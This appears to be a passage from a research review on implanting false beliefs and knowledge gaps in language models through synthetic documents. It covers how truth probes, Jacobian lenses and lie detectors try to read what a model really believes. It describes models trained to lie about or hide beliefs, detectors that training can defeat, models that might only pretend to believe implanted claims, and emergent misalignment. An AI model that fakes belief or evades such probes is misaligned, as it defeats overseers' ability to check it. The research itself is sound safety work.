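Researchers don't yet know whether implanted falsehoods will survive in more capable models. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting works at least as well in larger models. They tested six claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with one billion to 72 billion weights. Belief on open-ended questions was about the same across model sizes because it was already near its maximum. Larger models favoured the falsehood more on two-option questions and when they had to choose between the true and false accounts.

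OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 models followed the same pattern. OpenAI's training service did not accept plain documents, so Slocum and colleagues trained these models on invented conversations. The full GPT-4.1 model showed especially strong belief. The suggested explanation is that larger models generalise better from a small amount of training data.

Slocum and colleagues raise the opposing argument, that more capable models will be more likely to notice an implanted falsehood. A sufficiently intelligent model might recognise that the training documents are false, and then ignore them or only pretend to believe them. They say it is uncertain how effective their own method will be in increasingly capable models. Højmark and colleagues also say that their scan is especially weak evidence about smarter future models.

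Both arguments could be partly right, because a more capable model may learn a claim from documents more readily and also be better at finding what is wrong with it. Tests that compare models of different sizes measure the combined result, so better learning could hide better detection. The test that asks models to choose between two accounts comes closest to testing detection, and larger models did worse on it. But only two of the six claims were egregious, and Slocum and colleagues had refined their method on Llama 3 70B, which may have made it more effective on the large Llama model.

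In a better test, researchers would first implant a claim equally strongly in models of different sizes, which might take fewer documents for the larger models. They would then have each model critique a text containing the claim, and count how often its critiques included the true fact.

Of these results, those from o3 come closest to evidence from a frontier model, although o3 dates from 2025 and newer models are much more capable. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested had also not been through safety training. Later versions generally reasoned more about the implanted information than earlier ones, and in the related experiment with stated preferences they reasoned more about being tested, but none was observed to doubt the implanted information. So far, these results do not support the idea that stronger models notice more, but the implanted claims were about coding style,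 and such claims are much harder to refute than a false law of physics.

### Why a gap is harder to notice

A model can in principle catch a falsehood by comparing two things it knows. A gap offers only one side of such a comparison. To infer that someone withheld a topic, a model would have to reason roughly as follows:

1. This topic is well documented.
2. A model trained on ordinary text would know about it.
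3. I don't know about it.
4. The best explanation is that someone removed it.

The last step depends on how surprising the ignorance is. In terms of probability,

odds of removal after noticing = odds before × P(ignorance if removed) / P(ignorance if not removed)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would fail to recall an obscure protein 90 per cent of the time even after ordinary training. Removing the fact could then make failure at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely, so a failure is almost no evidence of removal. If the missing fact is in thousands of textbooks, ordinary training might fail to teach it only once in 1,000 times, and removal could make failure up to 1,000 times as likely. At that maximum, a model that had put the odds of removal at 1 to 1,000 would, after failing to recall the fact, consider removal as likely as not. By this argument, a model could notice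 a large gap in common knowledge but would have almost no chance of noticing the removal of one obscure fact.

Removing more material makes a gap more surprising, but it can also remove the information a model needs to detect the gap. If everything about a topic is removed, the model may have no information that the topic exists or that textbooks cover it, and so no basis for expecting to have information on it. A gap would probably be easiest to detect if related information remained, for example if the model retained a field's history, leading researchers and main journals but none of its results.

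Step 3 is also a problem because models often invent an answer where knowledge is missing. The RMU model that made up a description of Vioxx had no obvious failure to examine. A model's reasoning can look for the cause of a gap only after it has identified the answer as a guess.

The argument also has limits in the other direction, because some removal methods leave visible traces. Rathi and Radford's token-removal method replaced medical words with blank markers, so the training text showed that something was missing. Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it repeats symbols when asked about the removed topic, and a model reading its own output could recognise this as abnormal. A model could also have read that developers filter out certain topics, though the experiments with the Anthropic post suggest that general knowledge of a method may not lead a model to apply that knowledge to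 itself.

Some falsehoods, such as false reports of events after the training cutoff, may not contradict anything the model learned in training. Such a report also gives the model an answer, whereas a model with a gap may respond that it doesn't know. The gap is then easier to recognize as ignorance, even if the model never suspects that someone caused it.

Search tools could widen the difference, because retrieved text would contradict an implanted falsehood but only fill a gap. To infer that knowledge had been removed, the model would have to consider why it lacked such a widely available fact.

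The unlearning and filtering experiments described earlier measured answers and refusals, which cannot show whether a model inferred that someone had withheld a topic. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models could test this directly if both first received the same chat training. A researcher could ask each model how well it knows various subjects, including the removed one and others that are rare in training text, and then ask it to explain its weakest areas. If the filtered model inferred the removal, it should suggest removal more often for the removed subject than for the rare ones, and more often than the unfiltered model does. The researcher could also ask which subjects the developers had added to the training data. If the model named the removed subject again, it would only be naming a subject that stood out.

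## What probes of internal activations can detect

A model could represent an implanted claim as false without writing that it is false, so some researchers examine its activations as well as its answers. Standard probes mostly classify implanted claims as true. More specialised probes can identify many implanted falsehoods, but the difference they detect may have little to do with disbelief. With knowledge gaps, a probe can show that a model still has knowledge it doesn't state, but failing to find knowledge is only weak evidence that it is gone.

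### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token. Call this list of numbers h. The researcher then finds weights w and a constant b for which

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it leaves the model unchanged. To read a new statement, the researcher computes p from its activations and counts anything above 0.5 as "true".

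The researcher labels the statements as true or false, so the probe learns whatever best separates those two groups. This may be the model's own representation of truth if the model knows the answers, or it may be length if the true statements happen to be longer. Researchers therefore test a probe on other collections of statements, where such incidental patterns should differ.

A successful probe might support any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

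- **A researcher can tell implanted claims from genuine ones.** Something in the activations differs, which could be any trace that training left behind.
- **The model represents the implanted claim as false.** The activations resemble those for other statements the model takes to be false, such as "Paris is in Italy".
- **The model can use the difference.** The difference affects what the model writes or does, for example when someone asks it to check the claim.

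Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the implanted claim, through a small Qwen model before and after a basic version of SDF, and averaged the change in its activations. When they translated the average change into tokens, many of the tokens concerned the claim's topic. The change can therefore reveal the topic of an implanted claim but not whether the claim is true, since a true claim would presumably leave the same kind of trace.

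A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read from its activations. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that probes of open models recognised rhetorical analogies better than the same models did when prompted. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus matched the probes through prompting alone, so the task can be done that way. On analogies between stories, the probes had no such advantage over prompting the open models.

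### Implanted claims on a standard probe

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions from a database based on Wikipedia. They confirmed that the probe also worked on other sets of simple statements.

They then took multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim and paired each question first with the true answer and then with the false one, such as 350°F and 450°F. A question counted as belief in the implanted claim only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Random guessing would produce that result a quarter of the time.

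SDF claims usually passed, except for the most egregious ones. The probe's reading of the original fact also changed, which is evidence against a strong surviving belief in it, at least in a form this probe can detect.

But the probe also classified most claims supplied in a prompt as true, even though the model abandoned them when challenged. The prompt may change what the model represents as true while it is in context, or the probe may partly detect which answer the model is about to favour. In either case, the probe's classification does not show that a belief is deep.

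### A probe trained to find implanted falsehoods

In the stricter experiment, Slocum and colleagues tested whether anything in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, and also included 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic.

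A probe must be tested on a topic left out of its training data. The model's activations at each layer contain 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear probe to separate almost any few thousand statements, whatever their labels. The probe could therefore succeed on its training topics without finding anything they have in common, whereas success on a new topic means that it has found a pattern shared by several topics.

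The implanted true claims control for synthetic origin, because a probe that only detected whether a claim came from synthetic documents would reject them too.

The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues call the missed falsehoods linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. This is slightly stronger than the test supports, because a missed falsehood could still differ from genuine knowledge in a pattern that the other 59 topics do not share.

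Another version of the experiment left out the implanted true claims so that the probe could use synthetic origin as a clue. The probe then found claims about earlier events more easily, but it still missed some of them and all the claims about later events.

The subtle falsehoods show why it matters to keep the three claims apart. The probe caught them, yet SDF models mostly kept defending such claims under critique and debate. If the difference was available to the models, they did not use it. (The comparison is imperfect, because the debates used the 70-billion-weight model and the probe used the smaller one.)

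### Surprise, normality and hypotheticals

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine what one of these probes had learned. Some of the features concerned truth and falsehood, as expected. Others were active on hypothetical scenarios and pushed the probe's output towards "false". A third group responded to "normalness", meaning text that was statistically typical or culturally conservative, and pushed the output towards "true".

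The synthetic documents also contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected these words, which it could do even if the model believed the claims. The implanted true claims control for this only if their documents used such words equally often. They may not have, because a model may be less likely to call a true claim surprising.

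The probe might also have missed some false claims about recent events because they sounded normal. Many of them denied that something surprising had happened, and a probe that partly measures how normal a statement is would tend to classify them as true. The more obvious explanation is that the model knew nothing that contradicted these claims. Implanting a false but shocking event from after the cutoff would help separate the two explanations, since only the second predicts that the probe would miss it.

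The features for hypothetical scenarios are harder to dismiss. They may mean the model represents an implanted claim as true in an imagined world, which is neither full belief nor rejection.

### Making a model believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, read falsity from activations differently. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. Their main aim was to avoid this with a single model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt.

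The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about half a million documents covering roughly a thousand claims. Each document followed a tag containing the claim it assumed, and the training loss covered only the document. Some tags held true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged.

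The model was then tested on claims it had never seen. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 9 per cent. Training on 100 claims raised it to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent.

The model came close to versions of Qwen trained on one claim each by ordinary SDF on questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates. It did worse on claims about events after the cutoff, which give ordinary SDF little trouble, because it tended to cite the prompt for information it had no other source for. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, also acted on the claims in its tag, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time, which looks more like following instructions than belief.

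Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim and never mentioned its source. This raised the belief rate further, but the training may only have taught the model not to mention the prompt. They therefore needed a measure that did not depend on the model's answers.

### Reading falsity with a Jacobian lens

A Jacobian lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words. For each layer, it uses a matrix J that approximates how changes in the activations h would affect the final layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into a score for every token:

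scores = U · norm(J·h)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of its final activations, and U is its output matrix. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of 36. The table shows the readings just after the model had processed the whole claim.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
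|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The falsehood it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Falsehoods implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The two probe readings for ordinary SDF are the most informative. The reading for the implanted claim fell to almost nothing, but probes still detected other falsehoods in the same models, so a general loss of the ability to represent falsity cannot explain the drop.

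The result for the model trained to believe the tag is weaker, because its training lowered the readout more generally. Simple false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag gave a reading of 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, the trained models' readings were close to zero. Fitting a separate lens to each trained model made little difference, so the low readings were not just caused by using a lens fitted to the original model.

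The low readings have another possible explanation. A Jacobian lens measures which words the activations make more likely, and the training documents had been edited to remove doubt and any hint of the true fact. Training on them could therefore have taught a model not to follow a claim with words like "false", even if the model still represented the claim as false in some other way.

Sutradhar and Roger compared the readings with how the models responded when a user objected. They held four conversations about each of 80 false claims, with the claim in the tag, and objected twice in each conversation. The original model still held the claim at the end of 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the model trained to believe the tag and 55 per cent after reinforcement learning. The models with low falsity readings therefore abandoned the claims much less often.

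Within a single model, the relationship was less consistent. Before reinforcement learning, a claim's falsity reading was almost uncorrelated with whether the model kept the claim (rank correlation 0.03). Afterwards, the model gave up claims with higher falsity readings more often (rank correlation −0.37). The readout may track a real difference between models but still predict poorly which claims a model will keep when challenged.

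Ordinary SDF also made models more likely to classify nonexistent things as real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for models each trained on one false claim and 12 per cent for the model trained to believe the tag. Confidence in real entities hardly changed. These probabilities come from the models' outputs, but they are another reason to interpret a low falsity reading cautiously, since a model may have become more likely to accept unfamiliar claims in general.

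### When a probe misses a lie

When a probe classifies a claim as "true", the model may have come to represent the claim as true, or the probe may fail on models trained to say false things. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) provides evidence that the second possibility is serious. The paper studies lie detectors, which are meant to find cases where a model says something it believes to be false.

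Testing a lie detector requires models that actually believe their statements are false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight test models, each trained to hide something, and found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of them. The developers of some had checked only that the model behaved as intended. A model trained to underperform whenever a password is missing, for instance, may do so without representing its answers as false, in which case a probe that detects no lie could be correct.

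The survey's strongest case was a set of models trained to assume the user was a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Even in this case, one earlier model trained to assume a female user treated the user as male in 23 per cent of new situations.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion weights. They kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks where the belief should matter. They trained separate detectors for each model. The table gives median results, and chance is 0.5 on both measures. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers. Ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer.

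| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer still ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of its failure came from a badly placed threshold. But an investigator who does not know which answers are lies would struggle to correct the threshold. The "did you lie?" probe stayed accurate when a prompt, rather than training, produced the same gender-hiding behaviour, which suggests that training caused its decline in accuracy.

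A separate language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen only examples where the belief was visible in the reasoning. This bias is hard to avoid. Proving that a model holds a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection, so any collection of proven lies will favour lies that some method can detect.

Cooney's team studied lies about a model's own hidden behaviour, not about baking temperatures or gravity, and did not use SDF, so their results do not show that Slocum and colleagues' standard probe was wrong. However, a probe that works well on ordinary examples can still miss much of what training has hidden, as their results show. A probe's classification of a claim as true therefore needs support from the model's behaviour. SDF claims often have that support, especially the more plausible ones.

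### Beliefs that change with the context

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a more basic objection, that a language model may not have one stable belief for a probe to find. In one experiment, Google's Gemini was told in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it was hard to talk out of this identity. The effect was weaker when Gemini was told to pretend or was given a much less plausible character. The paper concludes that a plausible prompt can change a model's beliefs, so it is unsafe to assume that a belief measured in one context holds in another.

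The paper applies the same warning to SDF. One example is the model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it in a critique. Slocum and colleagues' standard probe read the answers to multiple-choice questions, so it could not show whether the representation changed between those two tasks. A simple extension would be to probe the same claim in both. If the probe switched from "true" to "false", the model would hold different beliefs in different contexts. If it stayed at "true" while the model criticised the law, the probe would be missing something that affects the model's answers.

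The paper also points out that a probe can generalise only if the model has some consistent internal pattern for falsehood. A machine that looked up every reply in a table could give false answers without any such pattern. Truth probes that work across several sets of simple statements suggest that language models have a shared pattern for falsehood in such statements. It is much less certain that this pattern extends to unusual contexts and to falsehoods instilled by training.

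### Looking for missing knowledge

A knowledge gap contains no false claim for a truth probe to detect, so it is more useful to test whether the model's activations still distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests this by adapting a police technique in which an investigator shows a suspect several details of a crime and looks for a reaction to the real one. The method gives a model a question with several possible answers and uses its activations to identify which one it represents as correct.

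This probe recovered concealed knowledge across several models and forms of concealment, so it offers a way to find knowledge that a model hides by saying "I don't know" or deliberately giving a wrong answer. However, a model trained to disguise its recognition could defeat the test. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the knowledge remains, but a negative one could mean that the model never had it, that unlearning removed it, or that the probe cannot detect it.

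Recognition is also easier than recall. A model might pick a protein's name from four options but be unable to produce it unaided, so a positive result may overstate what an ordinary user could get from the model.

Chance is a poor baseline for this test on WMDP-Bio, because a probe could beat it just by learning to pick the longest option. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without the relevant biology would be a better baseline. If a probe identified far more correct answers in an unlearned model than in one of these models, the difference would probably reflect knowledge that survived unlearning.

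*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) examines how a model represents a whole subject, without using candidate answers. It criticises earlier probes for confusing factual knowledge with the wording of the question. Its measure, activation fragmentation, is based on the finding that known subjects produce cohesive patterns of activations, while unknown subjects produce more scattered ones. In ten chat models from three families, the measure reliably separated known subjects, such as Harry Potter, from made-up ones that the models had never encountered.

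The paper's larger aim is to detect knowledge that unlearning has suppressed but an attacker could recover. Separating Harry Potter from an invented author is easier, because the two differ both in how familiar their names are and in how many facts the model has learned about them. If a name stays familiar after unlearning, a measure of familiarity could wrongly suggest that the facts remain.

A probe's results also depend on which layers it reads. If it reads only the layers RMU has filled with noise, it might find no knowledge even if earlier layers still contain it. Further training on the topic is a useful second test because it can reveal knowledge that a probe misses. Such training quickly restored the performance of Rathi and Radford's RMU model.

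It may be easier to detect with a probe that a topic was removed than whether the model still knows about it. The unlearning method RMU pushes activations for text on the removed topic towards one fixed direction, which a linear probe should be able to learn from a few examples. A researcher could then tell that the topic had been unlearned without knowing whether the model retained any facts about it. Filtering the topic out of the training data leaves no such direction, so activations for a filtered topic could look much like those for a topic that was merely rare in the training text.

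## Whether implanted falsehoods make a model doubt its training data

No published experiment appears to show that an implanted falsehood makes a language model doubt the rest of what it learned. The idea is reasonable, and a critic of SDF raised it in reply to Wang and colleagues' post on the method. The closest experiments measured other things, such as how well a probe separates true statements from false ones, or how often a model misbehaves on unrelated questions.

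### What would count as general doubt

A model has general doubt when finding one false claim makes it trust everything else it learned in training less. Suppose a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F works out that someone planted the claim. If it goes back to 350°F and is still just as sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it has corrected only one belief. It has general doubt if it also becomes less sure about Canberra, because whoever planted the cake claim could have planted that one too.

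A drop in confidence after a falsehood is implanted does not by itself show that a model doubts its training data, because almost any further training can make a model's answers slightly less reliable. A convincing test has to show that confidence falls on unrelated subjects, and that it falls mainly in models with knowledge of the planted claim.

General doubt about training data differs from a weakened internal distinction between true and false, which a probe could find even in a model that has detected no errors in its training data. It also differs from broad misbehaviour, where a model gives harmful or deceptive answers on subjects far from its training. A model could misbehave in this way without doubting anything it had learned.

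### The argument from one planted claim

The argument for general doubt has four steps:

1. The model finds that one of its beliefs is false and that someone planted it.
2. It held this belief in the same way as its others, so it cannot tell how any of them arrived.
3. Some of the others may therefore be planted too.
4. It should trust all of them less.

The critic of SDF made a version of this argument in an online exchange with one of the method's developers, warning that misleading models in this way would make them more paranoid. The developer accepted this as a risk for widely deployed models, but thought that telling the model about the practice would remove most of the risk. The developer compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will include some false information to thwart any student who wants to build a weapon. Students would probably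 still trust the professor on other matters. The developer was less sure about the critic's next point, that a deployed model may suspect it is in a laboratory test. If so, lies told to research models could make deployed models less trusting.

The analogy did not reassure the critic, who argued that a model has more reason to trust fine-tuning data, which developers curate, than web text, which always contains lies and spam. False claims in fine-tuning data might lead a model to distrust every signal it gets, or to reason in unstable ways about which signals are lies. The critic thought that telling the model about the planted claims would only confirm that its developers corrupt even their most trusted data. The critic added that AI models had written much of the passage making this argument, so models can at least state it when asked.

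Developers train models on synthetic documents that show AI systems behaving well, hoping that the models will imitate them. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a related worry about this practice, speculating that models with a good understanding of their own situation could develop paranoid personas that deeply mistrust their creators. That is distrust of people more than of facts, although one could lead to the other. A commenter on the post objects that this understanding would come too late if the model acquired it only at the end of training. The model would have to understand its situation while training on the documents, or recall them later in rich detail. The same difficulty affects step 1, because a model may hold a belief without remembering the documents that taught it.

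Steps 1 and 2 are also hard to satisfy together. A model is most likely to discover egregious falsehoods, but a specially trained probe could tell these apart from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues note that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might use such differences to infer which of its beliefs are false. It could then drop only those beliefs. The falsehoods that the probe missed give a better reason to doubt everything, but they are plausible claims about recent events, which a model is unlikely to recognize as false on its own. This problem would not arise if the developer announced that it had planted false claims, since the model would not have to find one itself.

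### How much one discovery should matter

Even if the argument is sound, it might justify very little doubt. The following calculation illustrates this with numbers invented for this report.

Let s be the share of a model's beliefs that someone planted. The model doesn't know s, so it spreads its probability over the possible values according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose average is a/(a + b). The sum a + b acts roughly like the number of beliefs the model has already checked. If it then checks n more and finds that k were planted, its new estimate is

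(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The table shows what happens when the model checks ten beliefs and finds one planted claim.

| Starting distribution | Estimated share before | Estimated share after |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Beta(0.01, 9.99) | 0.1% | 5% |

All the rows start from the same estimate and use the same evidence. They differ only in how firmly the model held that estimate, so we need to know how firmly it did before we can use the argument for general doubt to determine how much doubt is right.

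Suppose also that every planted claim is false and that the model is right about 95 per cent of its other beliefs. Its confidence in a randomly chosen belief should start at 94.9 per cent and fall to 94.8 in the first row, about 94 in the second and 90 in the third. The first two changes would be hard to measure, so if researchers observed no general doubt, that would not show that the model had reasoned badly.

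The estimate also depends on how many checks find no planted claim. If the model in the first row had checked 1,000 beliefs and found one planted claim, its estimate would be 2/2,000, or 0.1 per cent, the same as before the checks.

The calculation treats the checked beliefs as a random sample, but they probably would not be one. A model would check beliefs that already looked odd, and planted claims should be more common among those. On the other hand, a developer who can plant one claim for about $80 can easily plant more, so finding one might mean there are many. SDF also plants a background story with each claim, so a model that discovers the false baking temperature has much more reason to doubt what it knows about frozen butter than what it knows about Canberra.

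### Doubt that stays with one source

A model trained on implanted falsehoods might come to doubt only the kind of text that contained them, if it kept track of how reliable different kinds of text had been. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models can learn something like this.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing many of their names with random strings. Short definitions linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and each definition opened with one of two tags. For about a thousand people, the definition had the first tag and agreed with the questions and answers in the training data. For another thousand, it had the second tag and was always wrong. The tags were also random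 strings, so the model could learn which one to trust only by whether its definitions matched those questions and answers.

A second round of training used definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers to check them against. All of these definitions were correct, but the model made more use of those with the reliable tag when it later answered questions about the new aliases. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and was larger in bigger models.

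In another version of the experiment, each tag marked definitions that were mostly right or mostly wrong, instead of all right or all wrong. When the tags were consistent enough, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the trusted tag than on right ones with the distrusted tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested a tag the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this difference, and it makes the result harder to interpret as a simple growth of trust. The finding is slight evidence against general doubt, since the model had just trained on a source that was always wrong and still learned readily from an unknown one. But they did not compare this model with one trained only on reliable sources.

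This kind of trust affects how much a model learns from new text, whereas general doubt is about facts it already has. To limit that doubt to one source, the model would need a record of which facts came from that source. Models show little sign of keeping such records for ordinary documents, since the institutions named in synthetic documents made no difference to belief. Slocum and colleagues did find that replacing technical language with lay language weakened belief on some tests, especially when the model had to choose between a true and a false account. But that edit also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the reason.

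The two findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had a long and perfectly consistent track record, whereas a famous university mentioned in a synthetic article about cakes has no comparable track record in the training data. A model that poorly remembers where its beliefs came from might doubt more of them, because it could not confine its doubt to particular sources. It might also never begin to doubt, because the argument for doubt depends on where the beliefs came from.

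A model could use other cues to limit its doubt, such as the topic or when it learned something. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that activations carry information about training order, and a model that could read this information might doubt only what it learned last.

### A blurred line between true and false

One small, informal experiment seems at first to show general doubt. A researcher used SDF to implant three egregious claims in Llama 3 models with three and eight billion weights, one claim per model: the false baking instructions, the discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where someone calculates them. A truth probe then rated 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table shows the average probability of truth it gave them.

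| Training data | Smaller model, true statements | Smaller model, false statements | Larger model, true statements | Larger model, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False baking instructions | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| New dwarf planet | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics depends on location | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Neutral dialogues | – | – | 0.91 | 0.04 |
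| Truthful assistant conversations | – | – | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary mathematics | – | – | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The gap between true and false statements narrowed in all six models with an implanted falsehood, by an average of 0.08 in the smaller models and 0.15 in the larger ones. Fitting a new probe after training did not remove the effect. Neither kind of conversation changed the gap.

The mathematics control, which was not meant to implant anything false, narrowed the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the falsehoods did. Training on an unusual subject or style may therefore be enough to narrow the gap. The amount of training is another possible cause. In the larger models, the gap narrowed more as the number of synthetic documents rose from 40,000 for baking to 80,000 for mathematics, but the claims differed too, and the smaller models did not follow this pattern.

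The shifts also don't match the pattern that doubt should produce. A model that trusted its knowledge less should become less sure both that true statements are true and that false ones are false. In the larger models, ratings of true statements fell, but ratings of false statements hardly moved. In the smaller models, ratings of false statements rose, while ratings of true statements held steady. The smaller models' pattern looks more like gullibility, and it resembles Sutradhar and Roger's finding that SDF made models more willing to accept invented minerals as real.

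The same experiment tested whether an implanted claim changed related beliefs. In the smaller model, training on the baking claim raised the probe's rating of the claim from 0.27 to 0.80 and the average rating of 20 related statements by 0.27. In the larger model, the claim's rating rose by 0.38, but the average rating of the related statements fell by 0.02. Of the three claims, only the one about mathematics clearly raised the ratings of its consequences in the larger model.

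Related statements that started with very high or very low ratings shifted more than those in the middle, mostly towards the middle. A rating near zero has little room to do anything except rise, so this pattern need not reflect a general loss of confidence either. More importantly, general doubt should also affect statements on unrelated subjects, such as how long sloths can hold their breath, and those showed no systematic trend of this kind.

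### Misbehaviour after training on disbelieved answers

Implanted falsehoods can also have a more serious side effect, misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in ways its developers did not intend. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on harmful material in one narrow area can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that false but harmless material can do the same if the model disbelieves it.

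The researchers began with questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. One model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times to make them more wrong, and a second model graded all the results. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, the mildest error was Madrid, a middling one was London, and the worst was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level.

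After training on the mildest mathematical errors, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated test questions 4 per cent of the time, compared with over 60 per cent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 in strength on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The models lost little general ability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, one from the Gemma family.

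A second experiment changed one fact at a time, which is closer to an implanted falsehood. It used 12 facts that the original model clearly knew, including the result of the Brexit referendum and others about Pluto and mitochondria. For each fact, Qwen answered 120 questions under different instructions, and the researchers then trained it on the questions and answers alone:

- In the instructed version, the model had to answer incorrectly on the basis of a stated falsehood, for instance that Remain won the referendum, and never admit that it was false.
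- In the story version, the instructions described a world in which Remain had won, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.
- In the control version, the model gave the true outcome.

The control models misbehaved no more often than the original model. To explain the differences among the others, the researchers measured surviving belief, or how strongly a model still represents the true fact after training to assert a false one. They calculated it from a truth probe's scores:

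surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

The spread is a standard deviation, which puts all 12 facts on one scale. The value is positive if the truth still ranks above the implanted claim and negative if the claim now ranks higher.

Among the models trained on the instructed version, misalignment rose with surviving belief. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. The higher figure apparently leaves out Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. With only twelve facts, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.35 to 0.93, by the usual approximation.

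The story version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and for all 12 on one of the two sets of questions. Most of these models had negative surviving belief, meaning they had largely come to accept the falsehood. The difference between the versions was large for Pluto and almost zero for some recent news.

This supports the idea that asserting a disbelieved claim causes the misalignment, but surviving belief is not the whole explanation, because the story models misbehaved less even at equal levels of it. The first experiment also fits the idea less well than it seems to. After training on very wrong answers, models still favoured the truth in multiple-choice questions, but the truth probe was worse at distinguishing the trained answers from true ones. The most misaligned models in that experiment therefore had little surviving belief according to the probe, which is the measure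 the second experiment relies on.

Another possible explanation is that training on the instructed answers might teach a model to play the part of a liar, regardless of what it believes about Brexit. The model that wrote these answers was following an order to mislead, and some trace of that could remain even though a filter removed open hints. The instructed answers also scored higher on a measure of sycophancy for all seven facts the researchers checked.

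SDF is more like the story version, since both build a consistent world around the claim. This suggests that plausible SDF claims should cause little misalignment, while egregious ones should cause more because they leave more of the original belief intact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test SDF, so this is only a prediction.

Whatever its cause, the misalignment is not evidence of general doubt. The study did not measure whether the models had become less sure of unrelated facts or had inferred that someone had planted a claim. Misalignment was correlated with surviving belief, so the most misaligned models were those that still believed what they had learned about the fact, which is nearly the opposite of losing trust in it. The critic in the exchange about SDF described a similar state using the example of Soviet party members, who repeated what *Pravda* printed without necessarily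 believing it.

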